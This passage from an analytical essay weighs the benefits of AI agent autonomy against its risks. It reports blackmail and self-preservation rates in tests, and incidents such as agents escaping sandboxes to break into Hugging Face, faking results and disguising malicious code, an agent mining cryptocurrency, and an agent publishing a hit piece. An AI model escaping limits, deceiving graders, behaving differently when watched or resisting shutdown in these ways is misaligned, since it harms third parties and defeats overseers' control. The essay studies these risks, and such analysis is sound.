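The study also measured mistakes on tasks with a correct answer, and gave models no real opportunity to gain by resisting people. Anthropic's competing agents, by contrast, pursued their assigned goals for hours and adapted when others got in the way. Random errors may be more common on long tasks, but agents can also persist in pursuing their goals when their instructions set them against each other.

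### How well the tests predict real behaviour

Many of these scenarios leave an agent with few good options, and researchers often revise them until something goes wrong. Lynch and colleagues warn that their rates partly reflect which models they used to develop each scenario, so a low rate may only mean that they did not find a version that makes that model fail. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in everyday use. Biyani and colleagues found much lower rates in tests that start from ordinary work, which are better for estimating everyday behaviour.

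A model may act like a villain because the scenario reads like a story about one. Google's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found signs of this, as models that recognised a scenario as fictional sometimes played the part of a misaligned AI. Zhang and colleagues reply that an agent playing a part can still do real damage if it has real tools. This is true, but the cause matters for predicting when the damage will happen. If fiction triggers the behaviour, an agent handling invoices is less likely to show it than one asked to act like a rogue AI.

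**Recognising tests.** Models might behave well only because they suspect they are being tested. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This suggests that some tests underestimate the danger. The comparison is not conclusive, because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote and may have differed in other ways.

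Other results show that believing a scenario is a test has a weaker or opposite effect. In at least 95% of episodes, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B wrote in their private reasoning that Zhang and colleagues' scenarios were probably tests, yet they showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of them, respectively. Telling agents that they were in a test reduced the rate only from 68% to 60%. Google's researchers found that Gemini usually behaved more safely when it recognised a test, but sometimes misbehaved because it thought the test measured its ability to deceive.

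Researchers can also make tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average estimate was about 95% or higher for the two benchmarks, 79% for the tests built from real developers' conversations, and 81% for transcripts of genuine use. By this measure, the tests built from conversations were about as realistic as genuine use.

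Small changes to a prompt can produce very different results, as Palisade's shutdown tests showed. In Google's tests, removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" reduced sabotage, according to a reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*. This sensitivity makes a rate measured with only one prompt unreliable, and gives a reason to doubt that the models have a fixed desire to resist people. But it also means that telling an agent to act more independently could make it more willing to break rules, even if its permissions stay the same. The people who write those instructions are often trying to get more work out of the agent, and may not test for other changes in its behavior.

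## What systems in use have done

To estimate how often agents act against people in everyday use, researchers would need to know how many times agents have done so and how many times they have had the chance. Incident reports record some of the cases where agents acted against people, but most of the data on how often agents had the chance is in the records of the companies that run them.

### How much autonomy people grant

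In a study of its customers' agents, Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that a human was involved in some way in 73%. About 8,000 of the calls, or 0.8%, seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That share could rise as agents take on other kinds of work, because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake.

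Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. Users with about 10 sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic thinks people stop checking each action in advance as they gain experience, and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. If so, approval rates alone make experienced users look less careful than they are.

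An interruption is rarely a sign of conflict. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% of its stops are to get approval before acting. An agent with permission to do everything may therefore use only part of that freedom.

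In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. If incidents rose by half while use of the agents doubled, the rate of incidents per use would fall by a quarter.

These figures mostly cover customers using finished products. Three of the best-known cases of agents acting against people occurred in a company's internal tests, on a model developer's own computers and in an anonymous hobbyist's experiment, so the figures provide little evidence of how common such cases are.

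### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent gets a flaw in a program and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions allowed agents to use only that flaw. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

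OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, without open access to the internet. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents could run for days. They had a lot of freedom inside the sandbox, but no permission to do anything outside it.

Many of the exercises were impossible, because the named flaw could not lead to the flag. On July 8, an agent with an impossible exercise began leaving messages for other agents on a shared service meant for downloading software. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the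 533 that had already been using the service as a message board for at least four hours.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines, gained administrator access to part of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The agents also misused other people's accounts, and on July 19 agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems. They overrode human decisions and took resources they had no right to use, but did not injure anyone.

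### What the agents were trying to do

METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their private reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared computers or credentials | 66 |
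| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60% of these agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring, and roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's account gives more weight to the search for solutions. On both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score and had no particular hostility toward Hugging Face.

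The agents could have earned that score without the attack by submitting the correct flags. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they believed that an automated grader would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, though OpenAI was not using such a grader.

The agents' interest in computers and credentials fits Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will seek resources. Their attitude to survival fits his predictions less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, because the results would help the others. One message asked a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag too early, so they had little to lose. But an agent that valued its survival above everything else would not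 have volunteered.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because the email would have been manipulative. METR's search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it.

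The agents aimed much of their deception at a grader they imagined. At least 96 of the records, or about 7%, contained faked results, although the ones METR found were small tests. Agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, but one submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a routine diagnostic.

The evidence is less certain about motives than about events. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, but OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to one week of activity and could remove non-public information from the report. There was too much material for three people to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled the team.

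### How autonomy contributed

OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer. This is some of the most direct evidence that a longer horizon increases the risk of conflict, because OpenAI gave agents different limits on the same set of exercises. A longer run gave an agent more time to find the board and to run out of legitimate ideas.

Extra time seems to have been dangerous mainly when agents were stuck. Of the 898 exercises in OpenAI's tests, 198 have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of those agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. *Instrumental Choices* similarly found that agents broke rules more often when there was no other way to succeed. An agent with a solvable task might work for just as long without looking for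 a way around its restrictions.

The role of latitude is harder to judge, because the agents broke through the limits OpenAI had set. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave agents the software and instructions from Codex, its commercial coding product. Their tendency to break into systems outside the exercise could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. This suggests the same model can behave very differently under different instructions, but the software changed too, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of permissions.

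Training had also encouraged agents to ignore limits. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post with a particular update time on a website with no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. A less persistent model with the same permissions and as much time to work might have given up.

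The agents had very little independence. The attack faded on July 12, after many of them stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 main coordinators that METR identified. METR thinks something outside the agents' control shut them down. Hugging Face cut off the rest on July 13. Some of those agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait.

Agents' dependence on human-run computers limits the damage they can do only if the people running those computers notice in time. In this case, people could have stopped the agents much earlier if they had understood what was happening. On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier group of agents that were using the software service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, the staff found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI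 fixed the weakness it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. It did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI then stopped the exercises and shut down the research model and others derived from it.

### The mining agent and the rejected programmer

ROME is an AI agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers' paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes a training system in which agents practise multi-step tasks inside sandboxes. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), ROME opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency (using computing power to earn digital money). Its task authorised neither action. The direct loss was computing power that its developers had meant for something else.

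Of the three cases, this looks most like an AI acquiring resources because they are useful, since money can help with almost any goal. But the behaviour alone doesn't show why the agent did it. The agent might have planned to spend the money, or it might have copied a procedure that is common in its training text. Evidence that it tried to keep or use the money would make the first explanation more likely.

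The case also shows that it can be hard to limit what an agent does, because permission to run any command can include many actions that nobody meant to allow. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes checking an agent's connections against a list of approved destinations. This check could have flagged ROME's connection if the agent had opened it with a tool that recorded the destination, but not if it had used a general-purpose command line.

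Willison (2026) recounts a case from February 2026 in which an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. The change was meant to make the program faster. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused him of prejudice.

The agent had its own accounts and could publish without approval. Its anonymous operator later called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised, and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. In a later post copied by Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh wrote that the operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator left the agent running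 for six days after the attack.

The agent may have been following its instructions when it refused to accept the rejection. The operator said the instructions included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and that some of the wording may have changed without the operator noticing. Only the operator's word supports this account, and an anonymous operator whose agent has defamed someone has a reason to blame the agent. Still, the agent's autonomy clearly mattered, because if it had needed approval to publish, the operator would have had to read the post or approve it unread.

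### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Willison described the Hugging Face break-in as OpenAI's "accidental cyberattack", and there is plenty of evidence for this view. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible exercises, switched off safeguards, connected the agents to a shared service with serious weaknesses and restarted the tests after an earlier break-in. Calling such agents "rogue", as people often do, can make it sound as if nobody else was responsible. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* says that it is unclear whether the agents or the set-up were at fault when the agents exchanged messages.

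Others see the attack as a sign of what more capable agents could do. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" and reports that researchers don't think better security alone will prevent similar incidents. The agents' reasoning supports this concern. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and then continued, and weak security explains only how they got out.

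These views are compatible. Even if OpenAI was negligent in leaving its network open, that doesn't explain why the model looked for forbidden routes when it got stuck. Securing the network would not have changed that behavior, and fixing only the model would have left the network open to the next agent that misbehaved.

Calling an agent "rogue" also implies both that it broke its limits and that it had a purpose of its own. The OpenAI agents broke their limits, but their purpose came from the exercises and from training that rewarded high scores. ROME acted outside its task for unknown reasons. The agent that attacked Shambaugh may not have broken any rule its operator set. None of the three cases is good evidence that an AI had developed a lasting goal of gaining power over people.

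OpenAI attributes the break-in to a rare combination of events, which may explain its scale, but the behaviour behind it was less unusual. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which agents escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

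### Competition for chips and electricity

AI also competes with people for resources even when no agent does anything wrong. Data centres need the same kinds of memory chips as phones and computers. When these chips are scarce, companies building data centres bid against phone makers for them, and phones and computers become more expensive. The higher prices most hurt people who can afford only a cheap phone.

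Electricity could become another source of competition. Data centres already use hundreds of terawatt-hours a year, and the International Energy Agency expects this consumption to grow strongly, mainly because of AI. Where local grids can't keep up, data centres compete with households for electricity.

The ecological equations describe this kind of competition, but here people are causing it. Companies order the chips and build the data centres because customers want AI, or because investors expect them to. A chatbot that can't take actions still uses memory and electricity. AI can therefore leave people with fewer resources even if it has no latitude, horizon or independence.

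Autonomy could still make the competition worse. An agent that works for hours usually needs more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question, so longer tasks may increase demand. An agent that could rent servers with its own money would add demand that no person had chosen. For now, governments and companies can limit the competition by building fewer data centres or more power stations, without having to overcome resistance from the AI.

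### What incident records can show

A well-documented incident can prove that a type of conflict can happen outside a test designed for it, and can help explain how it happened. Before July 2026, people could doubt that hundreds of agents would organise an attack without being told to. The number of incidents is much less informative, because it depends on who looks for them and who reports them.

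The attack on Shambaugh became widely known partly because he wrote about it publicly. A similar attack on someone with no audience might have gone unnoticed. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) records the case using one of Shambaugh's own posts, and the database's title for the incident uses the word "allegedly" for the agent's publication of the attack. Press coverage doesn't always provide independent confirmation. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations he had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

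Companies have better records, but they may not look at them until something goes wrong. OpenAI found many of the earlier warning signs only when it reviewed millions of old runs after the break-in. A company that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither.

The same counts of reported incidents can fit either a rise or a fall in the true rate of incidents relative to use, depending on what share of incidents is reported. Suppose reported incidents rise from 20 to 30 in a year while the use of agents doubles. If the reported share stays the same, the true rate falls by a quarter. If better monitoring doubles the share, the true rate falls by more than 60%. If companies become more secretive and the share halves, the true rate rises by half.

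Even a known rate can mislead if it combines very different situations. If OpenAI had started 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the message board would have been only 6% of them. An average over all 20,000 would make the risk of joining the attack look small, even though nearly all the agents already on the board when the attack began took part.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let outside investigators examine the most serious ones. To measure the effect of autonomy, companies would also have to log runs without incidents, and record what each agent was allowed to do, how long it could work and whether its task was possible. OpenAI could compare agents with different time limits because it had records of both the agents that joined the message board and those that never did.

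## What autonomy adds and how to weigh it against the risk

People usually give an AI agent more autonomy to save time. Measuring that gain, like measuring the risk, requires comparing the same agent doing the same work with and without a person's approval.

Suppose a programmer takes six hours to write a piece of software, and a colleague takes two hours to review it. An AI agent can write it in half an hour.

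| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer writes it | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| Agent writes it | 2.5 hours | 0.5 hours |

If the company keeps the review, switching to the agent makes the work 3.2 times as fast, a gain that comes from capability. Dropping the review then makes the work five times as fast again, and that gain comes from autonomy. Dropping the review of the programmer's work would also have saved two hours, but it would have made the work only a third faster. As agents improve, human checks therefore take up a larger share of the total time, and companies have more reason to remove them. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports that review is already becoming the next bottleneck in software.

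The table does not account for mistakes. If one job in four has a fault that a reviewer would catch and that would otherwise take ten hours to repair, skipping the review saves two hours per job but adds an average of 2.5 hours of repairs. The gain from autonomy therefore depends on how often the agent gets the work right by itself.

### How much agents can do alone

In November 2026, METR updated its time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that each model completes half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

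This measures capability, but it also suggests when supervision is useful. Suppose an agent completes a 40-hour task half the time and is equally likely to fail at any point. It then gets through any ten-hour stretch 84% of the time. If it works alone and has to start again after each failure, it needs two attempts on average, or 80 hours of work. If a person checks each ten-hour stretch and the agent repeats only the ones that failed, it needs about 48 hours of work.

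The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so equal multiples don't represent equal progress.

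Agents do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5 was better than human experts at choosing experiments. On eight AI research tasks, it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so the difference came from judgement rather than programming skill. The two results may differ because it soon becomes clear whether an experiment was a good choice, while the value of a new test may take longer to judge. If so, requiring an expert's approval would do little to improve the choice of experiments but could still help in choosing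 what to study.

The research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own work, including designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its employees, and that a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. The November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

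Scores may therefore rise for some time without increasing the benefit of autonomy. As long as a person must check every chart, an agent that gets four out of five right needs as many checks as one that gets three out of five right. But Epoch removed one task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

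Whether autonomy is worth the risk depends heavily on the task, as OpenAI's results show. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for the systems that run finished models. A company with these results could reasonably let agents watch its training runs overnight while still reviewing all their changes to its core software.

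### Whether autonomy is speeding up AI research

Companies have the most to gain from autonomy if agents can improve AI itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These accounts conflict over how much AI has accelerated research, but neither implies that AI works alone, since an agent that needs steering can still save a researcher days.

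The gain looks larger at Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though this doesn't mean that progress has sped up equally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an outside assessment by METR, which estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of that increase to AI's contribution to research.

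Readers can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Staff surveys are a poor substitute. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey's small sample and framing, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers about how much AI helps. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

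None of these figures isolates the effect of autonomy. The company's speed-up includes gains from engineers who approve an agent's every step and from engineers who let it run all night, and only the second group gives the agent much autonomy.

### People alone, AI alone and both together

Experiments that compare people, AI and the two together come closer to showing what human involvement adds. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 such experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text.

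For example, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors evidently didn't know when to trust GPT-4 over their own judgement.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a person always improves an AI's work. But most of the experiments measured average accuracy, and a human check can lower the average and still be worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of an AI's good decisions, at a cost of $100 each, but prevents one $50,000 disaster in every 10,000 decisions. On average, the reviewer's mistakes cost $2 per decision, and preventing the disasters saves $5. An experiment with a few hundred decisions would probably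 include some of the mistakes but no disasters.

### When removing a check pays

Suppose a company pays a person $30 to approve each order an agent places, and a bad order would cost it $50,000. Removing the approval saves $30 per order but adds an expected cost equal to the increase in the chance of a bad order multiplied by $50,000. Removing it therefore saves money overall only if that increase is less than 30 ÷ 50,000, or 0.06 percentage points, which is about one additional bad order in every 1,667 orders.

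The company should base its decision on how much dropping the check increases the risk, rather than on the total risk. If 1% of orders are bad with approval and 1.05% without it, dropping the check adds only $25 to the expected cost of each order, which is less than the $30 the check costs. The company should then drop it even though the agent makes many mistakes, because the reviewer catches so few of them. It might do better to spend the $30 on a different safeguard.

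A reviewer who misses mistakes is less valuable. In the trial of permission policies described earlier, people who reviewed an agent's actions still allowed 40% of those that went too far. If a reviewer catches only 60% of bad orders, the approval is worth $30 only when at least 0.1% of the agent's orders are bad.

Applying the calculation to an average can also lead a company to keep checks it doesn't need. Suppose an agent places 10,000 orders, of which 500 are large. Without a check, 2% of the large orders would be bad, while the small ones are harmless. Reviewing only the large orders costs $15,000 and prevents all ten bad orders, which would have cost $500,000. Reviewing every order costs $300,000 and prevents the same ten. A company that looked only at the average would still review every order, because removing the check would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of harm per order,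 or $50 in expected losses, and a review costs $30. Anthropic found that about 0.8% of agents' actions seemed irreversible, which suggests that a few well-placed checks could cover many of the most serious risks.

Limiting review to dangerous actions works only if someone can tell in advance which actions are dangerous. An agent could also do serious harm through a series of small steps, none of which would trigger a review. To catch this, a company would need to monitor the whole task as well as the riskiest steps.

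### Where the calculation fails

**Losses that fall on other people.** If the company would pay only $5,000 of the $50,000 and its customers would bear the rest, its break-even point rises from 0.06% to 0.6%. It would then profit from removing a check even if doing so made harm almost ten times as likely as people as a whole should accept. Insurance or legal liability for the damage could correct this, but not for losses larger than the company can pay. A company with $10 million can lose no more than that, whether its agent causes $1 billion of damage or $100 billion.

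The risk of irreversible harm can make waiting valuable. Suppose a company's autonomous system would earn $10 million a year for 20 years, but has a 5% chance of a flaw that would immediately cause $2 billion of permanent damage. Starting now is worth 0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 2,000 = $90 million on average, which is better than never starting. But if a year of testing would certainly reveal the flaw, waiting is worth 0.95 × 190, or about $180 million, because the company gives up one year's earnings but avoids the damage. If testing would reveal nothing, waiting would only lose money, so the argument for delay depends on what people can learn in the meantime.

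Finally, the probability may be unknown. To be 95% confident that bad orders occur less than 0.06% of the time, the company would need about 5,000 orders in a row without a bad one. Even this assumes that orders are independent and that future orders will resemble past ones. But copies of a model may fail together, as when hundreds of agents joined the break-in at Hugging Face. No record of safe use can be long enough to establish the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If reasonable estimates of the added risk range from 0.001% to 1%, the expected loss from removing the $30 check is between 50 cents and $500.

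One response is to limit the damage instead of estimating its probability. If the agent could spend no more than $2,000 on an order, and a bad order could do no other harm, the break-even error rate would be 1.5%. The company could test for an error rate that high with about 200 orders. This approach works well when an agent can only spend money, but less well when it can write software or send messages, because the possible harm has no obvious limit.

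### Why firms may grant more autonomy than they want

Competition can lead firms to remove checks even if they would all prefer to keep them. Suppose two firms each earn $10 million a year with human checks in place. Removing the checks saves a firm $3 million and wins it $4 million of business from a rival that keeps them. It also does an average of $6 million a year in damage to the industry's reputation, split equally between the two firms. The table lists Firm A's annual profit first, in millions of dollars.

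| | Firm B keeps checks | Firm B removes checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps checks** | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| **Firm A removes checks** | 14, 3 | 7, 7 |

If B keeps its checks, A earns 14 by removing its own and 10 by keeping them. If B removes its checks, A earns 7 by removing its own and only 3 by keeping them. B faces the same choice, so both remove their checks and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the war between humans and AI in Salib and Goldstein's argument, but here the players are companies and the AI has no goals.

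Making each firm pay for the damage it causes would not be enough to make both keep their checks. If only one firm removed its checks, it would pay the full $6 million but still earn $11 million, more than the $10 million it would earn by keeping them, because it would take business from its rival. An additional fine of more than $1 million would make keeping the checks the better choice for each firm, whatever the other did. A law requiring checks would have the same effect if regulators could tell real checks from nominal ones.

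The result depends on customers preferring the faster or cheaper product. If they moved to the firm with better checks, as airline passengers do in Boudry and Friederich's account, competition would encourage caution. Firms might also agree on common standards, but the two-firm example includes only harm to the firms. If most of the damage fell on the public, both firms might prefer to remove their checks, and an agreement between them would not help anyone else.

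### Banning fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), all at Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people rise as people hand more control to AI agents. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code without limits set by people. They think that agents with partial autonomy offer a better balance of risk and benefit. One of their examples is from 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and realised it was false.

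The example strongly supports keeping a person in charge of rare and irreversible decisions. But the officers had other evidence to consult, and a person who sees only what an agent chooses to report would be a much weaker safeguard. The argument that risk rises with autonomy doesn't show how fast it rises, so it can't settle how much autonomy below the maximum is acceptable.

Adewumi and colleagues also oppose full autonomy, citing recent examples of AI acting against human values. At their highest level of autonomy, a system develops its own objectives. But a ban on that level would still let an agent spend money and run any command in pursuit of a goal someone gave it. Such a ban would probably have allowed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since their goal came from an exercise.

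An advantage of a ban over case-by-case calculation is that nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster. Supporters can also argue that a clear limit is easier to defend against commercial pressure than a flexible one. The limit would need a definition that companies could not satisfy by having someone approve an AI system's actions without reviewing them.

### Building capable AI without agency

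Another approach is to keep the capability and remove the autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories about the world and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would have no goals of its own and would not act. People could use it for research, or to estimate how likely an agent's planned action was to cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

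If it worked, this would provide some of the largest benefits of AI, such as new medicines, without giving a system a reason to resist shutdown. Used as a guard for other agents, it would also estimate the probability used in the break-even calculation. But its estimates would have to be very accurate. With a limit of 0.06%, a guard that estimated the risk of a bad order at 0.05% when it was really 0.5% would let through orders with an expected loss of $250 each.

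The main objection is that a question-answering system is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could query it for the action that would best achieve a goal, carry out that action, and repeat. Someone would probably do this, since an agent saves more time than an adviser. The proposal is therefore better protection against a system that develops harmful goals during training than against people who want an agent. Even so, a goal that came from a program people could read would be an improvement over one that came from training nobody fully understands.

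### Widening autonomy in stages

People could give a system more autonomy as evidence of its safety accumulates, rather than fix a limit in advance. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot of this kind that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the prescriptions after the AI has issued them. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week.

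The pilot increases latitude but not horizon or independence. The AI can also choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake could do at any stage.

If doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, they could be confident that it was below about 0.6%. If a doctor's review costs $30 and a serious error would cost $5,000, reviews break even at an error rate of 0.6%, so 500 patients would be just enough to justify ending them. If an error would cost $50,000, Utah would need about 5,000 patients, so the same stages could be reasonable for acne cream but reckless for heart medicine.

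The later stages also give doctors less chance to prevent harm. A review after the fact can't stop a wrong prescription, though a patient can usually stop using a cream. Weekly samples catch common faults but often miss rare ones. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and a doctor checks 20. Each week's sample has about an 18% chance of including at least one wrong prescription. On average, the fault would go unnoticed for five or six weeks, and about 11 patients would receive the wrong treatment.

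A staged scheme needs a limit on errors at each stage as well as a patient count, because many errors across 500 patients are a reason to tighten control. It also needs a way to return to an earlier stage. It should restart the count when the developer changes the model, since the old record may not apply to the new version.

Staging is least reliable for a capable agent that behaves differently when it believes people are watching. Such an agent could perform perfectly through the first 500 cases and misbehave only when reviews became rare. Random checks help because the agent can't tell which actions a person will inspect, but they may come too late if a single action could do irreversible harm. Some kinds of autonomy are also harder to reverse than others. A regulator can restore an approval step in a day but might be unable to take back control of an AI that ran on its own servers. In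 Lo and Zhao's model, an AI's incentive to help people can disappear long before it can manage without them, so a regulator would have to stop granting autonomy well before the AI became fully independent.

### The case against restraint

Delay can also cause harm. If an autonomous system would save 1,000 lives a year, six more months of testing would mean about 500 more deaths. To justify that delay, the testing would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by more than 0.05 percentage points. People who favour caution often leave out the deaths from delay, while people who favour speed often leave out the risk of disaster. Anthropic expects that AI able to build its own successors could bring enormous good in science and healthcare but might also increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

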